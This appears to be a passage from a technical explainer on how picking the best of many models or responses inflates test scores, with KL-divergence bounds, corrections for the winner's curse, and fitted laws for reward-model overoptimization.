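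The bound is smallest when each weight matches how often that candidate wins. It then equals the entropy of the winner's identity, which is at most log n and well below that if one candidate nearly always wins. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) bound the bias in a reported result in terms of the information that the choice of result carries about the noise. When the choice depends only on the results, that information equals the entropy.

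### Checkpoints and early stopping

Eight seeds with twenty saved checkpoints each give 160 candidates, so the bound is log 160, or 5.1 nats. Choosing the run contributes log 8, or 2.1 nats, and choosing the checkpoint within it contributes log 20, or 3.0. Checkpoints from one run are neither independent nor identically distributed, because the model at step 10,000 is trained from the one at step 9,000 and is usually better than the one at step 1,000. The team therefore can't subtract the nat or so that i.i.d. draws would allow.

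A uniform random pick among all twenty checkpoints is an odd base distribution, since it often gives a half-trained model. If the winner always comes from the last five, 1.4 of the 5.1 nats come from ruling out the first fifteen. A team that decides beforehand to consider only the last five has 40 candidates and a bound of 3.7 nats. Another option is to weight the checkpoints by past experience. If the final one wins 90% of the time and the other nineteen share the rest equally, the entropy of the checkpoint choice is 0.62 nats, compared with 3.0 for a uniform pick.

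Early stopping complicates the count because the scores determine how many checkpoints there are. Under a typical rule, a run ends when its validation score has not improved for three checkpoints, and the team keeps the best checkpoint so far. If the run can last at most twenty checkpoints, the bound on divergence is log 20, even if the run stops after seven. The divergence is then measured from the distribution produced by choosing a checkpoint number at random before training and continuing the run to that checkpoint.

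Counting only the candidates a team evaluated can underestimate the divergence. Retraining until a model passes a test with a 10% pass rate gives a divergence of 2.30 nats from the base distribution, but the logarithm of the number of runs needed averages only about 1.86.

When there is no cap on the number of checkpoints, the team can use weights that shrink with the checkpoint number, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for checkpoint i. These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. With them, shipping the seventh checkpoint contributes at most log 56, or 4.0 nats.

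### An effective n for correlated checkpoints

The 5.1-nat bound holds for any set of 160 candidates, even if all twenty checkpoints of a run are nearly the same model. An effective n is an estimate of how many independent draws would have offered as much choice.

One formula for the effective number of draws comes from research on backtests, which simulate trading strategies on past data. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) divides the square of the number of candidates by the sum of the squared correlations between all ordered pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself. Twenty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 between any two give 400/327.8, or about 1.2 effective draws.

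Nikolopoulos derives the formula's link to the top score for searches made up of families of similar candidates, and says that the formula doesn't describe extreme scores for every pattern of correlation. It can be badly wrong when all candidates share a component. For 160 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it gives 3.9 independent draws, but if the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 160 is expected to beat the average by as much as the best of 21 independent draws would.

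The spread of the scores gives a better estimate here, because a component that all the candidates share can't affect which one wins. For one pattern of correlation, *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) uses this to transform the scores of correlated trading strategies into independent ones without changing which strategy comes first. Removing the shared component leaves the spread within the group. In Hu and Tang's model (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026), the winner's expected lead over its group's average is that spread times a factor that depends on the number of candidates, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

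For the eight runs, suppose that test scores have a standard deviation of 1 point among checkpoints of the same run, that the runs' underlying levels have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that both distributions are roughly normal.

1. The variances are 1 within runs and 9 between them, 10 in total. The share between runs, 0.9, is the correlation between two checkpoints of one run.
2. The factor for twenty candidates is 1.87, so the best checkpoint of a run leads that run's level by 1.87 points on average.
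3. The eight runs' best checkpoints differ with a standard deviation of about 3.05 points. The factor for eight is 1.42, which adds 4.34 points.
4. The overall winner is therefore expected to lead the average candidate by 6.2 points, or 1.96 times the total standard deviation of 3.16.
5. The best of 25 independent draws has the same expected lead, so the effective n is about 25 and its logarithm is 3.2 nats.

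| Correlation between checkpoints of one run | Effective n, correlation formula | Effective n, spread of scores | log of the spread-based n, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 28 | about 90 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 25 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 8 | about 11 | 2.4 |

(Eight runs of twenty checkpoints, with equal average scores and no correlation between runs.)

Even at a correlation of 0.9, saving twenty checkpoints per run instead of one gives about three times as many effective draws.

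Real searches can be highly redundant. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose and revise trading strategies, about a hundred per search, and found that a hundred trials were equivalent to six to eight independent ones. The logarithm of the number of trials is then about 2 nats instead of 4.6. Image classifiers from separate projects also tend to make the same mistakes. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) examines leading models that average 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two such models are both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 63% expected if their mistakes were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves that this kind of similarity lets researchers evaluate more models on one test set without overfitting to it.

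The spread can mislead if the team pools all its candidates to measure it. Gençay's search estimated how good a score luck alone would produce by multiplying the spread of the scores so far by a factor for the number of trials. Adding mediocre near-duplicates shrinks the spread faster than it raises the factor, so the estimate falls. Going from 100 trials to 200 by adding candidates that score exactly the average would lower it by nearly a quarter. Gençay proposes two defences, a minimum spread fixed in advance and a threshold that can never fall. Saving a checkpoint every hundred steps can cause the same problem. Estimating the spread within and between runs separately, as in the calculation above, avoids most of it.

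An effective n describes how much the score could vary. It does not bound the divergence, because a tiny difference in score can decide which checkpoint is picked. If exactly one of the 160 checkpoints has a fault, and the fault adds a hundredth of a point to its score, selection could raise its chance of shipping from 1/160 to nearly 1 when the scores are close. The bound for a particular fault therefore has to use the full 160.

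### Parallel and successive rounds

A team can compare 100 candidates in parallel, or it can search in ten rounds, each time training ten variants, keeping the best, and starting the next round from that one. Either way, it scores 100 candidates.

The blind version of the successive search picks one of the ten variants at random in each round. Given the previous round's survivor, choosing by score makes any new model at most ten times as likely as choosing blindly would. Over ten rounds these factors multiply to 10^10, so the bound on the divergence is 23 nats, compared with 4.6 for a hundred candidates in parallel. If each round's variants are independent draws given their parent, the sharper formula gives a total of 14.0 nats.

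The 4.6-nat bound still holds for the successive search, but the base is now a random one of the 100 models the search scored. Most of those models descend from earlier winners, so that base already includes the effect of most of the selection.

Suppose each round of training gives every variant a one-in-ten chance of acquiring a new useful trait, and models keep the traits they have. After ten rounds, a lineage trained without selection has one trait on average, and has ten with probability one in ten billion. A team that keeps the best of ten variants each round gains a trait whenever at least one variant does, which happens in 65% of rounds. After ten rounds, its model has 6.5 traits on average, and has ten 1.4% of the time. The best of 100 separate ten-round lineages would have about 3.9 traits on average, and would take ten times as much training.

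Ordinary model development mixes the two patterns. A team might try twelve recipes with one run each, choose the best recipe, train it with eight new seeds and ship the best of those. The team has trained twenty models, but the limit is log 12 + log 8, or 4.6 nats, rather than log 20, or 3.0 nats, because the eight new runs all use a recipe that had already been selected.

Rounds compound even more when the team trains the next model to imitate all of the last round's winners instead of branching from one. Extending their two-round result, Sessa and colleagues observe that M rounds of best-of-N amount to best-of-N^M, and *Faster WIND* (2024) proves it. Ten rounds of best-of-ten are therefore equivalent to the best of ten billion draws from the original model, or 22 nats by the sharper formula. Sessa and colleagues repeat small rounds, such as best-of-two, to avoid drawing a large N at once.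 The self-improvement loops in Hu and Tang's study branch from the current instruction, choosing among four rewrites and the instruction itself, so twenty rounds could reach 20 × log 5, or 32 nats, after scoring 80 rewrites.

The same gap appears in data analysis. Smith compares k analyses fixed in advance with k analyses chosen one at a time, each after seeing the previous results. On N data points, the largest error grows like √(log k / N) for the fixed analyses but can grow like √(k/N) for the adaptive ones. For 100 analyses of 10,000 data points, these are about 2% and 10%, ignoring constants.

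### Common ways to miscount

Teams usually undercount n because they count only the models they remember. The count should include a run that someone stopped at step 2,000 because its loss looked bad, but not one that ended because a machine failed, since that failure had nothing to do with the model's quality. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) uses a ledger that records every distinct evaluation a search makes, whereas corrections for selection often rely on the author's own estimate. The ledger also includes the initial plan and the trials that existed before the search began, so a search with a budget of 100 candidates typically counts 102 to 104. The count can be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Nikolopoulos notes that standard corrections assume the researcher knows the number of candidates, while in modern machine learning that number is often implicit in an adaptive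 search.

Informal looks are harder to record. An engineer who reads a few outputs from each checkpoint and drops the ones that feel wrong has made a selection before the official test starts. Russo and Zou give the example of an invented analyst, Bob, who has data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. He looks at some plots, settles on one measure, drops half the genes and reports the strongest of the remaining 1,000 correlations. His plots could have led him to any pairing of gene and measure, so Russo and Zou count 6,000 candidates, which raises the limit from 6.9 nats to 8.7. The team should likewise count every model that its looks could have led it to ship.

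Miscounting is also easy when several people choose in turn, because each of them sees only some of the candidates. Suppose three teams each try five recipes with eight seeds per recipe. Engineers keep the best seed of each recipe, team leads keep their best recipe, and a manager chooses among the three remaining models. Counting only those three gives a bound of log 3, or 1.1 nats, but the company has chosen one of 120 models, so the correct bound is log 120, or 4.8 nats. More rounds of selection among the same 120 models would not raise the bound, because the winner would still be one of 120.

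Because the limit is logarithmic, some of these mistakes change it only slightly. A team that forgets half of its parallel candidates understates the limit by 0.69 nats, and one that forgets nine in ten understates it by 2.3. Forgetting an earlier round of selection can cause a larger error, because leaving out a round of best-of-n removes log n from the total.

The log n bound doesn't measure the effect of changing the training recipe. Suppose a team switches to new training data and ships the best of eight seeds. Its pick is at most 2.08 nats from a random model of the new recipe, even if the new data gave every seed a fault that the old recipe never produced. If the team chose the new recipe because it scored best in a comparison of recipes, it can count that choice as another round of selection, and the base becomes a random recipe from that comparison. If the team changed the data for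 any other reason, the base itself has changed, and only a direct comparison of models from the old and new recipes can show by how much.

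## How much the pick raises the score, and how much of the rise is real

Picking the best of ten seeds shifts the distribution of trained models by a divergence of at most 1.40 nats. The gain in score depends on how much the ten models differ and how well the test can tell them apart. If the team knows how widely the recipe's results vary, the divergence is enough to set an upper limit on the gain.

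### The most that K nats can buy

The ceiling applies to any quantity that rarely takes extreme values. Let X be the quantity, such as a model's test score, and let μ be its average under the base distribution P. Write E_P[…] for an average under P. Statisticians call X σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every number λ:

E_P[e^(λ(X−μ))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2)

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition roughly means that X has tails no heavier than that distribution's. Any quantity that stays within a range of width R satisfies it with σ = R/2.

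Let Q be the distribution after selection and K its KL divergence from P. Since K is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, any positive λ gives:

λ·(E_Q[X] − μ) − K = E_Q[log(e^(λ(X−μ)) · P/Q)]

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the right-hand side is at most log E_Q[e^(λ(X−μ)) · P/Q]. The weight P/Q turns the average under Q into an average under P, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits its logarithm to λ²σ²/2. Rearranging gives:

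E_Q[X] − μ ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A pick that moves the distribution by K nats therefore raises the average of X by at most σ√(2K). Applying the argument to −X gives the same limit on how far the average can fall.

| n | K by the sharper formula, nats | Ceiling σ√(2K) | Actual average lead, normal scores | Ceiling from log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
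| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

(The fourth column gives the expected maximum of n independent normal draws, measured from their mean. The last column is for candidates that are not independent draws from one base.)

For normal scores, the ceiling is only about 6 to 10% above the actual lead. Shifting the normal distribution up by a distance s, without changing its shape, would reach the ceiling exactly, with a divergence of s²/(2σ²) nats. The best of ten has a lead of 1.54σ, and a pure shift of that size would have a divergence of 1.18 nats. The actual divergence is 0.22 nats higher because the winners' scores are also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.59σ.

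The returns diminish quickly. Going from ten seeds to a hundred takes ninety more training runs and adds 0.97σ, while going from a hundred to a thousand takes nine hundred more and adds 0.73σ.

The ceiling also applies to quantities that nobody scored. Suppose the rate at which a recipe's models refuse harmless requests is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Picking the best of ten on an arithmetic test can't change the expected refusal rate by more than 1.67 percentage points in either direction. The change could easily be zero, as it is for the team that picks its model by file hash.

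The ceiling does not apply to scores with heavy tails. An exponentially distributed quantity is not sub-Gaussian for any σ, and the best of ten exponential draws beats the average by 1.93 standard deviations. Russo and Zou extend their version of the bound to such tails. A team whose recipe occasionally produces a model far better than the rest can therefore gain more than the table shows.

### True differences and test noise

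A test score is the model's long-run score plus noise. The long-run score is the average the model would get over endless fresh sets of questions of the same kind. The noise comes from which questions happened to be on the test and, if the model answers with some randomness, from which answers it gave. Only the long-run score carries over into use, and it is still a proxy for true reward, no matter how long the test is.

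For candidates from one recipe, the useful number is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from differences in long-run score. If long-run scores and noise are both normal and independent of each other, the arithmetic is simple:

expected real lead of the winner = share × measured lead

This works because models with a given score have an average long-run score that lies a fixed fraction of the way from the group's average to that score, and that fraction is the share. Hu and Tang prove this for groups of candidates that face the same test, and note that animal breeders use the same relation. When breeders select the heaviest animals, they can expect the offspring to keep only the heritable fraction of their parents' extra weight.

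Suppose a team tests ten seeds on 200 questions, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. To estimate the noise, the team counts how often one of two models gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. If this happens on 12% of questions, the noise in the difference between two scores has a variance of 0.12/200. Each model accounts for half of that, 0.06/200, which is 3 in squared percentage points. That leaves a variance of 1 for long-run differences between the models, or 1/4 of the total variance.

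The top seed scores about 3.1 points (1.54 × 2) above the average. A quarter of this lead, 0.77 points, is real, and the other 2.3 points are luck.

The ordinary error bar overstates the noise that affects the pick. A model with 75% accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, which is larger than the spread among the ten scores. But much of that error comes from the questions being easier or harder than usual for every model, which doesn't affect which one scores highest.

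In the same example, long-run scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the pick raised them by 0.77 standard deviations. That rise accounts for about 0.3 of the pick's 1.40 nats of divergence. The other 1.1 nats come from favouring models that were lucky on the test.

A longer test can therefore be worth more than extra seeds. With 800 questions instead of 200, the noise variance falls from 3 to 0.75, and the share of the measured lead that is real rises to 0.57. The measured lead shrinks to 2.0 points, but the real gain grows to 1.16. Training a hundred seeds with the 200-question test would give a real gain of 1.25 points, but would require ninety more training runs. A test with no noise would give a real gain of 1.54 points from the original ten seeds.

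A larger group tends to produce a larger lead, but once the share is known, the number of candidates doesn't change what fraction of the lead is real. With a share of 1/4, a winner that is 4 points ahead of its group is expected to be 1 point better in the long run, whether it beat 9 rivals or 900.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation they picked the rewrite that scored best on a small set of questions, then measured its real lead on separate questions. With 16 questions, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the formula's predicted share differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The formula overstated the share where a few rewrites were very bad, because it assumes a normal distribution, which makes such cases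 too rare. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the winner's curse the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An online entry on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, with normal error and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by that amount.

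The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated numbers but did not change this pattern.

Russo and Zou give a limit on the overstatement that does not require normal errors, independent errors or any knowledge of the true values. It follows from the inequality behind the σ√(2K) ceiling. Fix the n models and let the test questions vary. In the cases where model i wins, the noise in its score has a different distribution from usual. If the divergence between the two is K_i nats, the noise averages at most σ√(2K_i), where σ now describes the noise in a single score. Averaged over which model wins, K_i is at most I, the information that the winner's identity carries about the test results. The square root is concave, so the averaged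 bound is at most:

average overstatement ≤ σ√(2I) ≤ σ√(2 log n)

The last step holds because the identity of one of n models carries at most log n nats of information. The same log n limits how far the pick moves the distribution of models, but here it limits how much the pick can gain from errors in the test. Russo and Zou note that the bound becomes nearly exact as n grows if the models are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

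For accuracy on m independent questions, σ is at most 1/(2√m), or 3.5 points for 200 questions. The bound for ten models is then 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 points of luck in the example above, mainly because the bound's σ includes the error that all ten models share. With 10,000 questions, the bound falls to 1.1 points.

The information, I, can be far below log n. If one of ten models would win on 90% of possible tests and the others share the remaining wins equally, I is at most 0.55 nats instead of 2.30. The bound on the overstatement is then about half as large.

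Selection can inflate the score even with only one candidate, if the team adopts it only when it looks better than the current model. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a model worse by e, where e is also the standard deviation of the test noise. The change looks like an improvement only when the noise exceeds e, and in those cases the noise averages 1.53e. Adopted changes of this kind therefore appear to help by about half of e on average, although each one makes the model worse by e.

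### Best seeds on two thousand datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how far the best seed's score exceeds the average seed's on tabular datasets with yes-or-no labels. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Roth ran up to 100 seeds on each of 1,965 datasets from a collection of 2,047.

For random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, the best of five seeds beat the average by 0.012 AUC, the best of ten by 0.016, and the best of 100 by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because training reaches the same solution whatever the seed.

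These leads grow almost exactly as they would if AUC were normally distributed across seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.0104, the expected leads for 5, 10 and 100 seeds would be 0.012, 0.016 and 0.026. AUC may vary less than that on a typical dataset. In a separate check of random forests, Roth found a median standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027, so a minority of noisy datasets may account for much of the average lead.

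Roth assumes that models differing only in their seed have the same true AUC, and therefore treats the whole lead as luck. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation, because Roth did not measure whether the seeds produced different models. If the models' true AUCs do differ, part of the 0.016 lead is real.

The lead shrinks as datasets grow. In another of Roth's experiments, the best of ten seeds led by 0.137 AUC with 50 rows of data, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. If the lead shrank with the square root of the number of rows, it would still be about 0.037 at 5,000. Part of the drop may come from a change of datasets, since the figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets and the figure for 5,000 comes from 152 larger ones. A third experiment gives a lead of 0.045 for ten seeds, nearly three times the 0.016 above. None of these averages is a reliable correction for a team's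 own data.

When Roth picked the best of several algorithms and settings by test score, the lead was 0.053 with 2,000 rows and still 0.035 with 100,000, where the lead from picking among seeds had shrunk to 0.003. Roth attributes the lasting part to real differences between algorithms. On that view, and under the same assumption about seeds, 12% of the lead was real at 2,000 rows and 92% at 100,000.

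### A search that reported its best test score

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own AutoML system, a program that tries many models and settings on a dataset and keeps the best. It scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while the two rival systems used the test set once. Zhang and Zhao's system appeared to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

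Zhang and Zhao first estimated the bias with the formula σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard error of a test score and n is the number of candidates tried. The median classification test had 6,000 rows and average accuracy was about 75%, which gives a standard error of 0.56 points, and a search tried roughly forty candidates. Applied dataset by dataset, the formula gave a bound of 1.30 points. The program's median lead over the better of its two rivals on those datasets was 0.10 points, far too small to trust.

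They then reran the comparison on some of the datasets, choosing the model on separate validation data and recording every candidate's test score. On 58 datasets with full records, the best test score exceeded the chosen model's by 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 after eighty. The bound was about five times the measured bias.

Zhang and Zhao warn that the two figures measure somewhat different things. The bound limits the winner's lead over the average of equally good candidates, while the 0.27 is the winner's lead over a model already picked out as good on validation data. Also, the estimate of forty candidates came from the original run, but the median search in the rerun tried only sixteen. They attribute the rest of the gap to the shared test rows, as in the example of the ten seeds.

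On the 143 datasets in the rerun, the program's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. Choosing on the test set accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of this drop. Most of the rest came from computing time, since the program had been overrunning its time limit by much more than its rivals had.

The original result had looked overwhelming, with a p-value of about 10^−45 against one rival. Zhang and Zhao explain that their significance test only checked whether the program won consistently, and a bias that favours the same system on every dataset also produces consistent wins.

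### Loops that keep reusing one test

Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops show how the overstatement builds up over many rounds. Small models from Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, rewrote instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each of up to twenty generations, the loop chose between the current instruction and four rewrites, using the same small set of questions each time. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

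The experiment had preregistered main hypotheses and eight seeds in each of four settings. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the unused ones. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A newer model that started from a competent instruction had little room to improve. With 16 questions, its loops showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the loops showed gains of 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real.

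For rewrites accepted in the first generation, the normal model predicted the average overstatement well. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

Later steps overstated their gains by less than the model predicted. A plausible reason is that the current instruction's score already includes luck from earlier rounds, so a new rewrite has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in but did not isolate it as the cause. Lock-in may make a loop less likely to accept new rewrites, and may also leave it with an instruction chosen partly by luck.

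### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On a leaderboard, one provider's selection can affect everyone else's ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines what happens when a provider is allowed to test several variants privately and publish only the best.

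In a simulation of votes that used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's score from its wins and losses, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The expected maximum of 20 normal draws is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulated scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to give that lead.

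In another simulation, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better family because its provider submitted several variants and the other submitted only one. Some of the first provider's lead could be real if its variants differ in quality, but the ranking would still compare one provider's best model with another's typical one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the study's finding that, in practice, some providers tested many private variants and published only the best performer. The study also found that the Arena showed voters proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave the makers of proprietary models more data on what voters like.

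### Testing the winner again

The simplest way to remove the bias is to score the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. The choice then carries no information about the new noise, so I is zero in Russo and Zou's bound and the new score is unbiased. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, about a tenth of what the loop used with 16 questions.

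The fresh score can still be imprecise. With 64 questions, the typical error in Hu and Tang's reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. In the example of the ten seeds, suppose one model is right and another wrong on 12% of questions. The difference between their scores on 200 fresh questions then has a standard error of 2.4 points. The team would need about 8,000 questions to reduce that error to half of a real gain of 0.77 points.

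The fresh test also no longer guarantees an unbiased score if its results influence the choice of model. If a team retests its top three seeds and ships whichever scores highest, it has run best-of-three selection on the new questions, so the shipped model's new score is inflated too.

Setting questions aside for a fresh test can make the pick worse, because fewer are left for choosing. Hu and Tang picked a rewrite on half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this ended 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, though the difference was within the range of chance.

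### Correcting the score without a new test

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to combine each measured value with prior expectations before comparing the options. In the normal case, this means multiplying the lead by the share. Hu and Tang took loops that had chosen their rewrites on 256 questions and estimated the share from the results on 16 of those questions. On those 16, the winners' average measured lead was 5.0 points above the real one, and adjusting it by the estimated share brought it to within 0.6 points of the real lead. However, an estimate from a single run was imprecise, and adjusting the reported gains of whole runs still left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings.

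The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of a score, is also too narrow for a model picked because it scored highest. The Bonferroni correction allows for this selection by dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the candidates, which for ten models widens the interval to 2.81 standard errors either side. The correction is valid however the scores are related, but it widens the interval to account for all ten models even if eight never had a chance of winning.

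*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which assigns most of the allowed error to models that could plausibly have won.

1. Take a hypothetical set of long-run scores for all the candidates and ask whether the measured scores are plausible under it. Every measured score must lie within some distance of its hypothetical value.
2. Use the same distance for all models near the top of the hypothetical ranking. For a model further down, allow at least half of its gap to the top. Such a wide margin uses up almost none of the error allowance, so the distance for the leading models can be smaller.
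3. Collect every long-run score for the winner that appears in at least one plausible set. The range from the lowest to the highest is the confidence interval.

Zrnic and Fithian prove that this interval contains the winner's long-run score at least 95% of the time, even if the errors in the scores depend on one another in unknown ways. If all ten models are close, the interval is as wide as the Bonferroni one. If two are close and the rest are far behind, it extends about 2.24 standard errors, and if one is far ahead, it approaches the ordinary 1.96. The interval extends further below the winner's score than above it, which fits the direction of the bias. The calculation requires every candidate's score, so a team that kept only the winner's can't use it.

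## How much divergence a reward model bears before true reward falls

Selecting harder on a learned reward model can lower true reward. When Gao and colleagues optimized a language model's responses against one, true reward rose, levelled off and then fell. They measured how far each method had moved the distribution of responses from its starting point, and fitted formulas that estimate how far it can diverge before true reward falls. In the example of the ten seeds, a quarter of the winner's measured lead was real. If a fixed fraction of each extra point always carried over into use, selecting harder would waste effort but never do harm.

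### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues took their setting from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions using human feedback. Their gold model was that project's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations. The starting model in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.
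2. The starting model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for validation.
3. They trained each proxy on the remaining comparisons.
4. They optimized responses against the proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

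They shifted the scores so that the starting model averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting model's average.

On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as n grows. Gao and colleagues ran the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a proxy of 12 million parameters. A single draw gave a muddled answer about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. The best of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

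The pothole answer also shows that the gold model, like the proxy, is an imperfect judge, since most people would prefer the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from human preferences, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation.

### Getting the whole curve from one pool

To plot gold reward against n, Gao and colleagues estimated the average result of best-of-n for many values of n, using the rank-weighting estimator from an appendix to *WebGPT* by Nakano and colleagues. The earlier example of best-of-3 with ten models used the same estimator on a small scale.

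Draw a pool of N responses and sort them by proxy score, from rank 1 for the worst to rank N for the best. Now imagine every possible group of n responses from the pool. The response at rank i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. If G_i is its gold score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is:

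estimated gold reward of best-of-n = Σ (from i = n to N) [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · G_i

The weights add up to 1 because every group has a winner. The estimate is unbiased because every group consists of n independent draws, so each one is a fair trial of best-of-n. The groups overlap, but an average of unbiased estimates is still unbiased.

With 1,000 responses, the naive method gives only 100 separate trials of best-of-10, while the rank method averages over all 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Because these groups share members, precision improves much less than it would if they were independent. The same 1,000 responses can also be used for every other n up to 1,000.

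The estimate gets less reliable as n approaches N. The top response has weight n/N, so in a pool of ten it has 30% of the weight for best-of-3, half for best-of-5 and all of it for best-of-10, where the estimate is just that response's gold score. Aouad and colleagues went up to n = 8,192 with pools of 8,192 responses, so at the largest n only averaging over 128 prompts reduces the noise.

### The two laws

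Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The square root makes d behave like a distance. For example, shifting a normal distribution twice as far quadruples the KL divergence and doubles d. They found that gold reward R follows a different law for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

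In both laws α sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline builds up. Both are fitted, depend on the proxy's size and training data, and differ between the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of divergence. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence for the law than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

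The law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues fixed this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but that version extrapolated much worse. They also looked for a law for the proxy score and found no satisfactory one. For best-of-n, the proxy score looks linear in d but bends slightly downwards, enough to make a linear fit poor.

### Where true reward peaks

The best-of-n law gives a budget directly. The slope of d(α − βd) is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β. The peak is therefore at a divergence of:

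K = α²/4β²

The maximum gold reward is α²/4β, reached at d = α/2β. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives that distance as the maximum score. Gold reward returns to its starting level when α − βd = 0, or d = α/β. This point is twice as far as the peak, so reaching it takes four times as many nats.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β, which is zero at:

d = e^(α/β − 1)

At its peak, the gold reward is β·d. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence in nats.

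Gao and colleagues plot α and β against proxy size instead of listing the values, which would apply only to their prompts and gold model. But the budget depends only on the ratio α/β, so a few possible ratios show its range for best-of-n.

| α/β for best-of-n | KL at the peak, nats | n at the peak | KL at the return to the start, nats | n at the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 147 |
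| 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 9 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 147 | 16 | 24 million |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 25 | 200 billion |

(These ratios are illustrations, not measurements. The values of n come from the formula log n − (n−1)/n.)

With a reasonably good proxy, best-of-n can go past the peak in true reward, but n would have to be enormous for the result to be worse than a random pick, whereas with a poor proxy 147 draws might be enough.

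The laws also show how much of the gain a team loses by missing the peak. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

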